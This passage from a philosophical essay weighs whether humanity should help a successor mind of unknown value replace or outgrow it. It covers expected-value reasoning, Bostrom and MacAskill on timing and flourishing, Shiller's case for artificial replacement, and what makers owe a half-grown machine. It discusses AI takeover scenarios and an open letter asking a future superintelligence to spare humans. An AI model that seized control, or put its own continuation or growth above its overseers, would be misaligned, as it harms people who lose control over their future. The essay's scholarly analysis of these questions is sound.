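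Rejections matter less if people can test again. Suppose they retest every successor that fails, and the second test's errors are independent of the first's. A good successor then has a 96 per cent chance of passing one of the two tests, and an empty or bad one has a 36 per cent chance. With the middle column's values, retesting is worth 288 − 7.2 + 9.2 = 290, more than helping now. With the last column's values, it is worth 225.2, more than a single test.

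People would do better still if they could take back their help. They could start at once, see what the successor was like and stop if it was empty or bad, which would be nearly as good as a perfect test. Roden's case for creating posthumans to evaluate them is strongest when help is reversible. But people can take back only help that leaves them in charge, such as care or a limited supply of chips.

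### If nobody knows the probabilities

The figures of 30, 50 and 20 per cent do not come from any survey or experiment. A defender who takes "unknown" seriously may say that such numbers are meaningless. People would then need some other way to choose, because helping, unlike the wager in Yudkowsky's table, can turn out worse than the alternative.

If people give each possibility the same probability, their decision can depend on how they list the possibilities, and a decision this important shouldn't. With the three possibilities in the original example, helping is worth (100 + 0 − 100) ÷ 3 = 0, less than the 20 from not helping, so people should not help. If they count a good machine and a good augmented human as separate possibilities, helping is worth (100 + 100 + 0 − 100) ÷ 4 = 25, so they should help.

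They could choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Helping might lead to −100 and never helping gives 20, so they would never help. This rule is too cautious, because they would still never help if a good successor were worth a billion. The verdict against helping also depends on the example's assumption that the human future is certain to be worth 20. Humans might destroy themselves or end up under a permanent tyranny, so never helping could also turn out terribly.

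Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest possible maximum regret, where regret is the difference between what people get and the best they could have got. In the original example, never helping risks a regret of 80, if the successor would have been good, and helping risks 120, so people shouldn't help. If a good successor is worth 1,000 instead, never helping risks 980 and they should help. If a bad one is worth −1,000, helping risks 1,020 and they shouldn't. This rule at least takes account of how much is at stake, but it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a probable one.

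It is more useful to ask how likely a good successor must be for helping to beat never helping. If the chance of a bad one is 20 per cent, the chance of a good one must be above 40 per cent in the original example. That threshold falls to 4 per cent if a good successor is worth 1,000, and rises to 22 per cent if a bad one is also worth −1,000. People may be able to say that the chance is clearly above 4 per cent even if they can't say what it is. If they can't, they have a good reason to find out more before they choose.

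Complete ignorance about the successor's value is no reason to help it grow. Good and bad outcomes of the same size would be equally likely, so they cancel out in the expected value, leaving only the loss from displacing humanity.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Suppose someone adds to the example a one-in-a-million chance that the successor is worth a trillion. This adds a million to the expected value of helping. The 20 for the human future and the −100 for a bad successor are then too small to affect the decision.

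But there might also be a one-in-a-million chance that the successor is worth minus a trillion, perhaps because it fills galaxies with tormented minds. That would cancel out a one-in-a-million chance that it is worth a trillion. If the chance of disaster is two in a million, helping is worth about minus a million. Nobody knows enough about successors to tell which chance of disaster is right, so nobody can use this calculation to decide whether to help. There is also some tiny chance that humans, left alone, would eventually create something worth a trillion. If that chance is one in a million, it adds a million to the expected value of never helping.

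Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. The victim multiplies the tiny chance of getting the reward by its size, and hands over the wallet.

Real arguments about the future can take a similar form. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden recalls a claim that Bostrom made in 2013 about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Bostrom wrote that reducing this risk by a millionth of one percentage point has an expected value at least a hundred times that of a million human lives. The calculation assumes a future with at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking the idea literally. His unease is reasonable,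 since a leader who did so could use the idea to justify almost any cruelty that seemed to make the future very slightly safer.

One way to stop tiny chances of enormous value from dominating the calculation is to limit how valuable any outcome can be. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,000 units, a one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome adds only 0.001. But if the limit applies only to good outcomes, tiny chances of terrible ones will still dominate. Another way is to ignore very small chances, but then a laboratory could divide a 1 per cent risk of disaster into 10,000 steps, each with a one-in-a-million risk, and ignore them all.

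Neither proposal is fully satisfactory, but we don't need a complete theory here. If a defender of helping the successor relies on a one-in-a-million chance, she should expect her opponent to cite another that supports the opposite conclusion. She would do better to give evidence that good successors are reasonably likely.

### What delay costs

In the example, testing took no time. A defender of immediate help could say that every year of testing delays the successor by a year, and that the loss is enormous.

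Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how large the loss might be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He used estimates that advanced machinery could use each star to power 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup>. Dividing the supercluster's total by the figure for one brain implies that a century's delay in settling it loses about 10<sup>38</sup> simulated human lives, or 10<sup>29</sup> every second. Even if only biological humans count, and each star could support ten billion of them, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

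Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority, ahead of settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the good lasts for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it, which is the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of risk that the whole thing fails.

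By this reasoning, a century of testing in the original example would sacrifice almost no value. If a good successor's value of 100 is spread evenly over a billion years, a delay of a hundred years loses 0.00001, while the perfect test gains 24. A defender of haste therefore can't rely on the size of the future, because a century of delay takes a smaller share of a longer and greater future.

Bostrom also assumed that these lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, since people commonly think that current lives are worth living and an advanced civilisation could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. The assumption is plausible for human settlers, but nobody knows whether it holds for a successor. If its members' lives were bad, each second of delay would be a gain. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the idea, notes that people often use the phrase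 for failed or flawed expansion rather than for delay. An empty successor that filled the supercluster would be a waste in this sense, however early it arrived.

Waiting loses more expected value if something else might destroy everything in the meantime. Take the middle column of the table, where a perfect test is worth 314 and helping now is worth 280. Suppose the test takes a century, each year brings a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, and a successor that people helped today would end this danger. The test is then worth about 284, only slightly more than helping now. If the annual risk is 0.2 per cent, the test is worth about 257 and people should help now. Anyone who argues against waiting on these grounds needs to show both that the background risk is high and that an untested successor would remove it without bringing a similar risk.

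### Delay and the people alive today

The case for patience is weaker for someone who cares mainly about people who already exist, because if a successor were delayed by a century, nearly all of them would die before it could help them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that forecasts of technology are so unreliable that we should allow at least about a 1 per cent chance that some people then alive would survive to enjoy the settlement of space. He added that even a 1 per cent chance of billions of years of life could be worth an enormous amount. Someone who cares mainly about existing people therefore has to balance safety against speed.

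Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people alive now have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

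When safety can improve with time, Bostrom's model often favours waiting a few years at most. Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon passes, and also when it is very slow, because people keep dying while little improves. By the same reasoning, people should not spend decades testing a successor if the test teaches them nothing in that time. Bostrom also describes a 2021 model by Binder, in which people should keep waiting as long as their chance of success grows each year by a larger percentage than the background risk reduces it. If another year of work would raise the chance from 90 to 91 per cent and the background risk is 0.5 per cent a year, they should wait.

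Bostrom's 1,400 years of life come from a superintelligence that cures people, and nobody would gain them if it replaced humanity instead. He is not arguing for a successor, and successionists can use his case for urgency only if their successor would also cure people. He also leaves out the interests of digital minds and future generations, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that any overall verdict would have to consider other important factors.

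Häggström still finds the paper alarming. He cares about future generations, whom the calculation omits, and he suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of being killed in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. The comparison with surgery supports him, because a surgeon has to ask the patient, and here one operation would be performed on everyone, from the old and desperate to six-year-olds.

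*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. This surprised its author, who also worried that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even more risk. An elderly billionaire who owns an AI laboratory may therefore have a much stronger reason to hurry than the rest of humanity.

### The long reflection

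Some people who want to avoid haste propose a long reflection. Once humanity was reasonably safe, it would spend perhaps centuries or more working out what is valuable before it did anything it couldn't undo. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays published by Forethought, MacAskill (2025) treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", his term for a state in which society can guide itself to a nearly ideal future without yet knowing what that future is. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views would flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully and keep many futures open.

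The philosopher William MacAskill thinks people should assume that they have almost no idea what the best possible futures would look like. The argument from unknown value starts from nearly the same premise, but MacAskill concludes that committing now to any particular future would be a great mistake. His conclusion is the better one, provided that waiting is safe and people learn from it.

Humans might reflect for centuries and still settle on an error, or the most powerful people could decide what counted as thoughtful. If only unaltered humans took part, they might also never discover goods that humans can't conceive of. People alive now would lose the most, since those who died during the reflection would miss whatever was learned. Everybody would also have to wait together, so each country would have a reason to cheat.

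MacAskill is somewhat hopeful about that last problem. He thinks that people in power today would not want to gamble on a new world order, and that rival countries would usually find out if one of them began to race. They would also face the same choice repeatedly, so they could reward each other's restraint.

MacAskill also suggests making new laws and institutions explicitly temporary. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for a permanent arrangement started five years later, and countries joined more readily because the first terms were temporary. MacAskill thinks this approach would suit AI rights, because nobody yet has the wisdom to settle them.

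A society could give a successor some rights or authority for 20 years and then vote again, which would make a step that looks final more like a test. But the society would have to be strong enough to refuse renewal, and a successor might use the 20 years to take that power away. MacAskill admits that even human groups might waste a great deal jockeying for influence when a grant came up for renewal. Temporary grants are therefore safest when they are small and made early, before a successor is powerful enough to ignore the expiry date.

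### Survival and flourishing

Someone in a hurry might reply that the human future isn't worth protecting so carefully, because it will probably fall far short of what is possible. MacAskill gives numbers that seem to support this reply. He defines Surviving (*S*) as the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century, and Flourishing (*F*) as how good the future is if it does, measured as a share of the best future that people could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is then roughly *S* × *F*.

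For illustration, he puts *S* at 80 per cent and *F* at 10 per cent, which he says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making any future in which people survive as good as possible would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

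The ratio depends heavily on the starting figures. It is 9,801 with survival at 99 per cent and flourishing at 1 per cent, but only about 1.9 with survival at 65 per cent and flourishing at 50 per cent. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill explains that with flourishing at 10 per cent, his argument holds as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 90 per cent, though it gets much weaker as the risk rises. This is because flourishing is the larger problem whenever *S* is greater than *F*.

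The factor of 36 compares the sizes of two problems, and people may be much better at solving one than the other. MacAskill considers this the most serious weakness in his case. A government can stockpile masks or pay for safety research on its own, but it needs other governments' agreement to settle who owns distant stars or what machines deserve.

MacAskill's numbers don't support helping a successor of unknown value either. He thinks the best futures are a narrow target that people would probably miss by default. If so, a successor would probably miss it too, unless somebody had shaped its goals carefully. He accepts that a society run by AIs could reach a nearly ideal future, but only if the AIs arrived at the right moral view and wanted to act on it. A successor that merely came sooner or grew larger would raise neither *S* nor *F*. The calculation also assumes that *F* is above zero,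 which may not be true of a successor's future.

Haste may lower the chance of a good successor, which the invented example held fixed at 30 per cent. MacAskill makes a similar point about catastrophes. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and flourishing at 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and flourishing at 1 per cent. Expected flourishing is then 10 per cent. But if people learn that they have just prevented a catastrophe, the chance that their world is badly run rises to 95 per cent, and expected flourishing falls to 1.9 per cent. Similarly, a laboratory that skips its tests because a rival is close behind has probably been careless about other things, including its machine's goals. People who must decide quickly whether to help should therefore expect a worse successor than people who have time.

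MacAskill advises improving an AI's values as well as keeping it under control. An AI that cared about people to some degree might take over without violence, leave them a flourishing society on Earth, and use the resources outside the solar system for itself. It might use them for something worthless, for torture, or for a civilisation that was alien but good, depending partly on how good its values were. Improving those values would help a successor grow in moral understanding, and might be useful even if nobody wanted a successor. He concedes that if people had failed so badly at safety that an AI took over, they would probably have failed to give it decent values too.

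### A letter to a future AI

Option value could also give a successor a reason to be patient with humans. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) is a letter to a machine that has not been built yet, asking it to spare humanity. The letter mostly assumes that the machine would neither love nor hate people, but might have other uses for their atoms.

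The letter begins with option value. A machine that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more, and it might discover a reason to want humans. If it has killed them, it will have to bring them back, which may take more resources than keeping them alive, and the revived humans would trust it less. If it is determined to kill them anyway, Miller and colleagues ask it to at least make sure first that it can restore them. They add that there may be a universal morality it has yet to discover, and that it may have misunderstood its own goals. If it isn't sentient, they ask it to wait at least until humans have made a superintelligence that is.

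This argument is sensible when the machine is uncertain, keeping humans takes few resources and killing them is hard to reverse. But a reader who replied in the role of a machine with a worthless goal thought the protection would be brief. The machine would keep humans "in some form" while they might be useful and then work out the best strategy, so they shouldn't "expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". Option value disappears once there is nothing left to learn. An earlier appeal, *Message to Any Future AI*, partly answers this objection because it was meant for a young AI, cleverer than humans but still improving itself and not yet all-powerful. Such a machine would have the most to learn and so the most reason to hesitate.

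Much of the rest of the letter relies on small chances. The machine might be in a simulation that tests its behaviour, its makers might have hidden a trap in its programming, or powerful aliens might be watching how it treats the species that made it. These arguments have the same defect as the one-in-a-million chance of a trillion, because the machine can think of opposite possibilities. The aliens might, for example, distrust any machine that let a quarrelsome species survive. One reader objected more generally that one could challenge the letter's assumptions with equally implausible ones.

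Another reader feared that arguments of this kind would replace a risk of extinction with a risk of suffering. A machine that kept humans only in case they proved useful would not need many of them, or need them to be happy. It could keep a few hundred in cages, or store some frozen embryos. To protect people's lives as they are now, it would need to care about them, or at least expect that it might come to care. Miller, the economist among the letter's signatories, nevertheless says in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* that humanity's best chance is for a machine without human values to see some practical benefit in preserving people. He cautiously puts the chance of survival between 10 and 40 per cent.

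Chakrabarti (2025) rewrote the letter with a smaller request. He asks only that the machine put off replacing humanity, perhaps for hundreds of years, and consult a reasonably large number of thoughtful humans first. By "replacing" he means killing, enslaving or tormenting people, or ruining the conditions they need to live. He doesn't object to a machine that controls the rest of the universe without doing any of these things, and he accepts that the child may eventually become the parent. He also notes that talk of expected value assumes the machine thinks roughly as utilitarians do, which it may not.

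## Whether there is a duty to create a better successor

The fourth premise of the argument from unknown value is that nothing people owe to others or to themselves outweighs the reason to help a successor grow. To test this premise, we first need to know what kind of reason that is. A successor may have very great value if somebody makes it, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to make it.

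### Who could complain

Suppose a laboratory has a conscious machine running and a design for a second one. The engineers would make the first machine worse off by tormenting it, but they would make nobody worse off by leaving the second unbuilt, because its mind would never exist. The two machines might be equally valuable, but only the first has interests that give it a claim on the engineers.

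People can wrong beings who don't exist yet. Someone who buries leaking poison under a playground wrongs the children who will play there in fifty years, assuming the same children will be born whatever he does. But the second machine will exist only if the engineers build it, so they wrong no one if they never do.

The engineers may have a reason to build the machine anyway, simply because the world would be better with it. But they would not owe it to the machine to build it. If they did, they would also wrong each of the countless other possible minds they chose not to build. Agar's advice to avoid a post-person's needs by not creating one also depends on our not owing it to possible beings to create them.

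### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that people should engineer the extinction of humanity and use the Earth's resources for artificial creatures with better lives. His argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love.
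2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy, so artificial lives could be much better than human ones.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures could turn them into more well-being than humans can.
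5. Humans could die out in relative comfort.

The first two premises are predictions about technology. The others depend on population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares futures containing different people. The third, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, requires that one future can be better than another even if it is better for nobody in particular. Caring about average well-being would be enough to support the fourth if each artificial creature had a better life than the human it replaced. But Shiller also thinks creatures that need no farmland would make resources "go a lot farther", so more of them could exist. To count the additional creatures as a gain, he needs something like the total view, on which every extra good life makes the world better. To get from the fifth premise to extinction, he must also treat lives as interchangeable, so that an artificial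 creature's happiness fully makes up for the absence of a human who would have lived instead.

Shiller supports the third premise with a principle that most people already accept, that they shouldn't benefit themselves when doing so does far more harm to future generations. For example, it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for profit, even though a different energy policy would cause different people to be born. He can't find a good reason to accept this principle and reject his own. Since almost any large policy changes who will exist, "harming" the future and "failing to benefit" it both amount to choosing a population with less well-being over one with more. He adds that if only harms counted, people could hardly adopt any long-term policy, because nearly all such policies do some harm as well as good.

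The last point can be answered, because the good things in a life can make up for the bad without being a reason to create that life. A vaccine that gives a child a sore arm and protects her from measles is good for her on balance, but nobody concludes that people should have more children in order to vaccinate them. Shiller's other point is harder to answer, and whether it succeeds depends on the views of procreation discussed below.

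Shiller considers three objections to replacement. The first is that imperfection gives human lives their depth. He replies that people would be very lucky to have exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could build in whatever imperfections were good for a creature. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, and humans would still need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He thinks artificial creatures could be more diverse than people, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities if their existence mattered.

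This last concession weakens his case for extinction. If a few human communities would use a trivial share of resources, letting them continue would take almost nothing from the artificial population. The argument from limited resources may therefore support a smaller human population, but it gives very little reason for humanity to go extinct.

Shiller proposes that humanity could dwindle without force or suicide as each generation had fewer children, and the last humans would have artificial company. He thinks this would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but he accepts that people may have a right to have natural children and that those who refused might do nothing wrong. He declines to say whether replacement would be a moral obligation, so even if he is right about everything, he hasn't shown that there is a duty.

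His argument also requires people to know what they are making. He grants that it is very reasonable to doubt whether anyone could tell if they had created an artificial mind, and he allows sceptics to read his paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. Someone who thinks a successor's value is unknown should reject the second premise, at least until designers can check that the lives they create are better.

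If humanity is going to die out anyway, much less is at stake, because the successors would take nobody's place. Lavazza and Vilaça would create robotic successors to preserve something of human values if the Earth were about to become uninhabitable, but they reject making them to hasten human extinction. Even if people owed the successors nothing, they might have their own reasons to make them, as a dying novelist wants someone to publish her last book.

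### The procreation asymmetry

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony, but few think it is wrong not to have a happy one. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the procreation asymmetry, and Frick (2014) defends it in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. On this view, people have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would predictably be too miserable to be worth living, but the prospect of a good life is no reason to create anyone.

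If this is right, the joys of Shiller's artificial creatures are no reason to create them. People might still want them as companions or workers, but humanity would have no duty to make room for them.

*A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* discusses the worry that it is inconsistent to count a possible being's misery against creating it but not count a possible being's happiness in favour. A defender can answer that a miserable being exists and suffers because of what its makers did, whereas a happy being that nobody created never exists to miss anything. This explains why only the miserable being could complain, but it doesn't rule out that people have a reason to create happy lives, even if they owe it to nobody.

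McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, describes a case that raises a problem for the asymmetry. A woman has a condition that will leave any child she conceives now with almost no sense of smell, and so less able to enjoy food. If she takes medication for six weeks first, she will conceive a child with a normal sense of smell. She and her partner are impatient and conceive at once. Most people think she should have taken the medication. But a child conceived later would have been a different person, and the only predictable difference is that its life would have contained more good. If the good in a possible life is never a reason to create it, the couple had no reason to wait.

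A defender of the asymmetry can reply that the reason is conditional. Nobody has to have a child, but people who are going to have one should choose the child with the better life. Julian Savulescu's Principle of Procreative Beneficence takes this form, and it gives the right answer about the couple. However, it also supports Shiller's argument, and he appeals to it himself. Humanity is going to have descendants of some kind, so if artificial ones would have better lives, the principle seems to favour them. He thinks their being made of silicon would make no moral difference.

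The couple's choice differs from humanity's, though. After waiting six weeks, the couple would still have what they wanted, a child of their own. Shiller would have them raise an artificial creature instead, which many people would not regard as a slightly better way of getting the same thing. A conditional reason can be strong enough to justify a short wait but too weak to justify giving up human children altogether. Whether people may prefer human descendants simply because they are human is a further question.

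McMahan's own solution is a weaker asymmetry, in which there is a reason to create happy beings but a stronger reason not to create equally miserable ones. He developed it in reply to Christopher Belshaw, who holds that suffering always gives people a reason to prevent it, while pleasure gives them no reason to produce it unless someone desires it. Belshaw concludes that it is wrong to have children even if their lives would be worth living, because a baby's pleasures can't make up for its pains. McMahan objects that people sensibly accept a painful operation to live longer, so good things can outweigh bad ones within a life. He sees no reason why the good things should count for nothing when people decide whether to create a life.

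How much weight happiness gets matters a lot when a successor's value is uncertain. Take the invented successor with a 30 per cent chance of being worth +100, a 20 per cent chance of being worth −100 and a 50 per cent chance of being worth nothing, and suppose it would take nothing from humans.

| Weight given to the successor's happiness | Possible good | Possible bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
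| Full weight | +30 | −20 | +10 |
| Half weight | +15 | −20 | −5 |
| None | 0 | −20 | −20 |

People have a reason to create this successor if they give happiness more than two thirds of the weight they give misery, and a reason not to if they give it less. Under the full asymmetry, which gives possible happiness no weight in favour of creating a successor, even a small chance of misery counts against doing so. This view is hard to accept, because it would also count against having almost any human child. But even someone who accepts the asymmetry only in part will need much better evidence that a successor's life would be good.

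### Effects on particular people

Some philosophers think that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some particular person. On this person-affecting view, replacing humanity would not benefit Shiller's artificial creatures, because they would not have existed otherwise and so could not have been worse off. Living people who wanted children or grandchildren, however, would lose something. The view blocks Shiller's conclusion more completely than the asymmetry does, because it also rules out the conditional reason to choose the better descendant.

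But it gives the wrong answer about McMahan's couple. Their child can't complain that they should have waited, because if they had, someone else would have been born. If only effects on particular people matter, the couple did nothing wrong. The same reasoning excuses a generation that wrecks the climate. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a more responsible environmental policy would very probably lead to a different, better-off population instead of making the same people better off.

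Shiller's argument is strong against opponents who condemn the polluters, because they must accept that people can have reasons to choose a better future even when no individual would benefit. But they don't have to treat such reasons as equal to the claims of people who exist. They can think that the couple should have waited six weeks, and that the polluters should have paid a little more for electricity, while denying that anyone has to give up their own future so that happier strangers can exist. Neither this position nor Shiller's appeal to a "comparatively" low cost specifies exactly how much sacrifice is too much.

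Impersonal views, on which a better future need not be better for anyone, have their own problem. If only total well-being matters, a billion wonderful lives are worse than a large enough number of lives barely worth living. If each wonderful life is worth 100 and each drab one 1, just over a hundred billion drab lives are enough. Parfit called this the "Repugnant Conclusion", and *Eigenism* (2026) applies it to AI, since a utilitarian seems to have to trade human civilisation for enough mildly contented digital minds.

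*Eigenism* tries to avoid this result by giving individuals the most moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to the community. It uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member adds to a group, averaged over all the orders in which members could join. Suppose a village needs one translator, whose work is worth 10. A sole translator would have a Shapley value of 10, while ten identical translators would have a value of 1 each, so the total would still be 10. By this measure, creating many interchangeable AIs would add little, however contented they were.

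That does block the trade, but if the measure also decides how much a being's suffering matters, it gives the suffering of duplicates too little weight. Ten identical translators with toothache are in ten times as much pain as one, even though nine of them offer the village nothing new. It would be safer to say that a duplicate may add little to a community but has as much claim to pain relief as the original.

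### Rueda on the interests of posthumanity

Jon Rueda's *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* considers biological successors rather than machines like Shiller's. If parents made heritable changes to their children's genes, then after many generations their descendants might be unable to have children with unaltered humans and would count as a new species. Rueda formulates a Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, under which people have a moral duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than the human and transitional forms before it.

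He derives the principle by extending Savulescu's advice for parents to humanity as a whole. If parents should choose the child with the best prospects, perhaps humanity should choose the successor species with the best prospects. He worries that this could make human extinction a duty. Suppose each posthuman had twice the well-being of an average human. A posthuman population 40 per cent smaller than humanity would still have 20 per cent more total well-being, so a strict utilitarian would prefer it. People would then be required to let humanity die out, rather than this being a heroic sacrifice beyond the call of duty.

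As Rueda notes, the duty would be strange, because humanity would have to fulfill it by disappearing. That alone doesn't make it incoherent, since a soldier can have a duty to hold a bridge until he dies. But the soldier owes this duty to people who already exist, unlike a successor that humanity has yet to create.

Rueda also has to explain how posthumans who don't exist can have interests. A preference utilitarian, who wants people to get what they prefer, can say that there are no posthuman preferences to satisfy yet. Rueda turns instead to the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that possible people with good lives ahead of them have an interest in existing. This is hard to make sense of without imagining them waiting somewhere to be born. Rueda could drop the talk of interests and just say that more well-being is better, but then his principle would be the same as the total view.

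The philosopher David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, and that not creating someone deprives nobody. Deke Caiñas Gould replied in 2021 that existence might not harm future minds very unlike ours. He added that the good of their lives might outweigh the harms of human life in the meantime, which would justify having children. *Future minds are not a challenge to anti-natalism* (2023) rejects this defence. If Benatar is right that nobody misses a life they never had, parents can't justify their children's suffering by pointing to the happiness of minds that would otherwise not exist. Most people don't share Benatar's view of human life, but they can still object to burdening one group to create a happier one.

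Rueda ultimately rejects his own principle for three reasons. First, many people would refuse enhancement, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, perhaps with new inequalities or violence. Second, the generations in between and laboratory animals would bear the burdens of creating posthumans who might never appear, for example if an asteroid struck halfway through the project. Third, people don't know what posthumans would value. Posthumans might be dissatisfied with their own well-being and seek their own extinction to make way for something better.

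The first two objections would be weaker if the change were voluntary and required little sacrifice. The third would remain, because people can mean well without knowing what an unfamiliar kind of being will want from its life.

### Vaccari on unknown benefits

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, the philosopher Andrés Vaccari makes this objection central to his case against the claim that people should become posthuman because posthumanity would be a better state than humanity. He argues that a defender of this claim must be able to imagine posthumans as enough like us for a comparison to make sense, and must judge them by values that people widely share.

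Vaccari thinks nobody can make the comparison, because posthumanity would result from countless choices by parents with different values, and those choices would affect each other. If half the applicants for a fixed number of jobs enhance themselves, the other half may have to do the same to keep up, and nobody ends up better placed than before. Greater abilities also don't reliably lead to better lives. He borrows the example of Cynthia, who has great empathy and could have been a kind social worker, but uses her gift to sell imaginary properties to pensioners. He concludes that the benefits of posthumanity are unknown and that an unknown "cannot be a reason".

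Bostrom replies that something can be among a person's values if she would value it once fully acquainted with it. A man who has never heard Bach's Mass in B minor may already have values that the Mass would satisfy, and people may similarly have values that only posthumans could fulfil. Vaccari answers with Agar's example that posthumans with a keener sense of smell might come to treasure the scent of dog excrement, which gives nobody a reason to want children who love it. He also objects that Bostrom's advice to explore new ways of being gives no direction, since acquiring gills, wings or eyes that detect radio waves would all count as exploration.

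Vaccari is right that people can't justify a particular change by saying only that it might lead to goods they can't conceive of. But he goes too far in saying that an unknown can't be a reason. Governments fund basic research without knowing what scientists will discover, and they are often right to, because earlier research has a good record and a failed experiment usually does little harm. An unknown benefit can be a reason when there is evidence that benefits of that kind are likely, but there is no record for successors comparable to the one for research.

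Vaccari's objection is weaker against Shiller than against Bostrom. Shiller wants creatures without arthritis, cruelty or early death, which people already know are bad, so he doesn't rely on inconceivable goods. Defenders of replacement therefore have a stronger case if they promise familiar improvements rather than unknown greatness. To his credit, Vaccari applies his objection to pessimists too. He denies that a dreadful posthuman future is a reason to reject enhancement unless someone can show that it is likely.

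### When the successor is already growing

Suppose the engineers start building the machine they designed. After a year, it is conscious, can feel pain and can remember last week, but it is still far short of its planned abilities. The asymmetry no longer settles what they owe it, because the machine now exists and can be better or worse off.

A successor's makers have duties like those of parents, since they deliberately brought a dependent being into the world. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that creates an AI named Emma, and lists several ways this is morally worse than having a child. OpenMind makes Emma for its own purposes and has no plan to love her. It can foresee the harm it will do by shaping her to be safe, and it may create and destroy many earlier versions of her. A company also has no well-being of its own, so it can't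 claim, as parents can, that raising offspring is part of a good life.

These points are meant to show that creating Emma may be wrong, but they also affect what OpenMind owes her afterwards. A driver who carelessly injures a pedestrian has to do more for him than a passer-by does. If a company creates a needy mind for profit and can foresee the harm, its responsibility is at least as strong as a parent's. Its lack of affection is no excuse, just as a father who never wanted his child still has to support her.

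It doesn't follow that the makers must help the machine reach its full planned size. McMahan argues that how bad it is for an individual to die depends both on how good the rest of its life would be and on how closely memory, character, beliefs and desires would connect its present mind to its later one. A newborn baby has only a weak interest in what happens to it at thirty, because the adult will remember nothing of its infancy and have a very different mind. The baby has a somewhat stronger interest in avoiding pain tomorrow, because the same stream of consciousness will probably still exist to feel it.

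We can apply this to the half-grown machine by multiplying how good each future would be by how closely the machine is connected to it, using invented numbers. If it grew into a magnificent successor with a life worth 1,000 but almost nothing in common with its present self, the connection might be 0.01, and its interest in that future would be 10. If it grew modestly, into a mind with a life worth 50 that kept its memories and character, the connection might be 0.9, and its interest would be 45. The modest future would be better for the machine that exists now, even though it would contain far less value. Turning the machine into the magnificent successor might be more like creating somebody else than like raising a child, and the makers would then face the same question as they did with the design in the drawer.

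Unlike a baby, a young machine might have plans, and it might badly want to become magnificent. Its makers should take that wish seriously, but they don't have to grant it, just as parents can take a daughter's ambitions seriously without risking their neighbours' home to fund them. Their strongest duties are to relieve the machine's suffering, to avoid giving it needs they can't meet, and not to destroy it merely because it has become inconvenient. If they can't tell whether further growth would be safe, they may be able to pause it and keep an intact copy. It might not notice any loss from a short pause, but a permanent one would be hard to distinguish from death.

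A laboratory can avoid obligations to a digital mind by not creating it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists avoiding such obligations as one reason people might never create digital minds. That is a respectable reason not to build a mind that is still only a design, but it can't excuse a laboratory for neglecting one it has already made.

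## Whether people may favour humanity over a better successor

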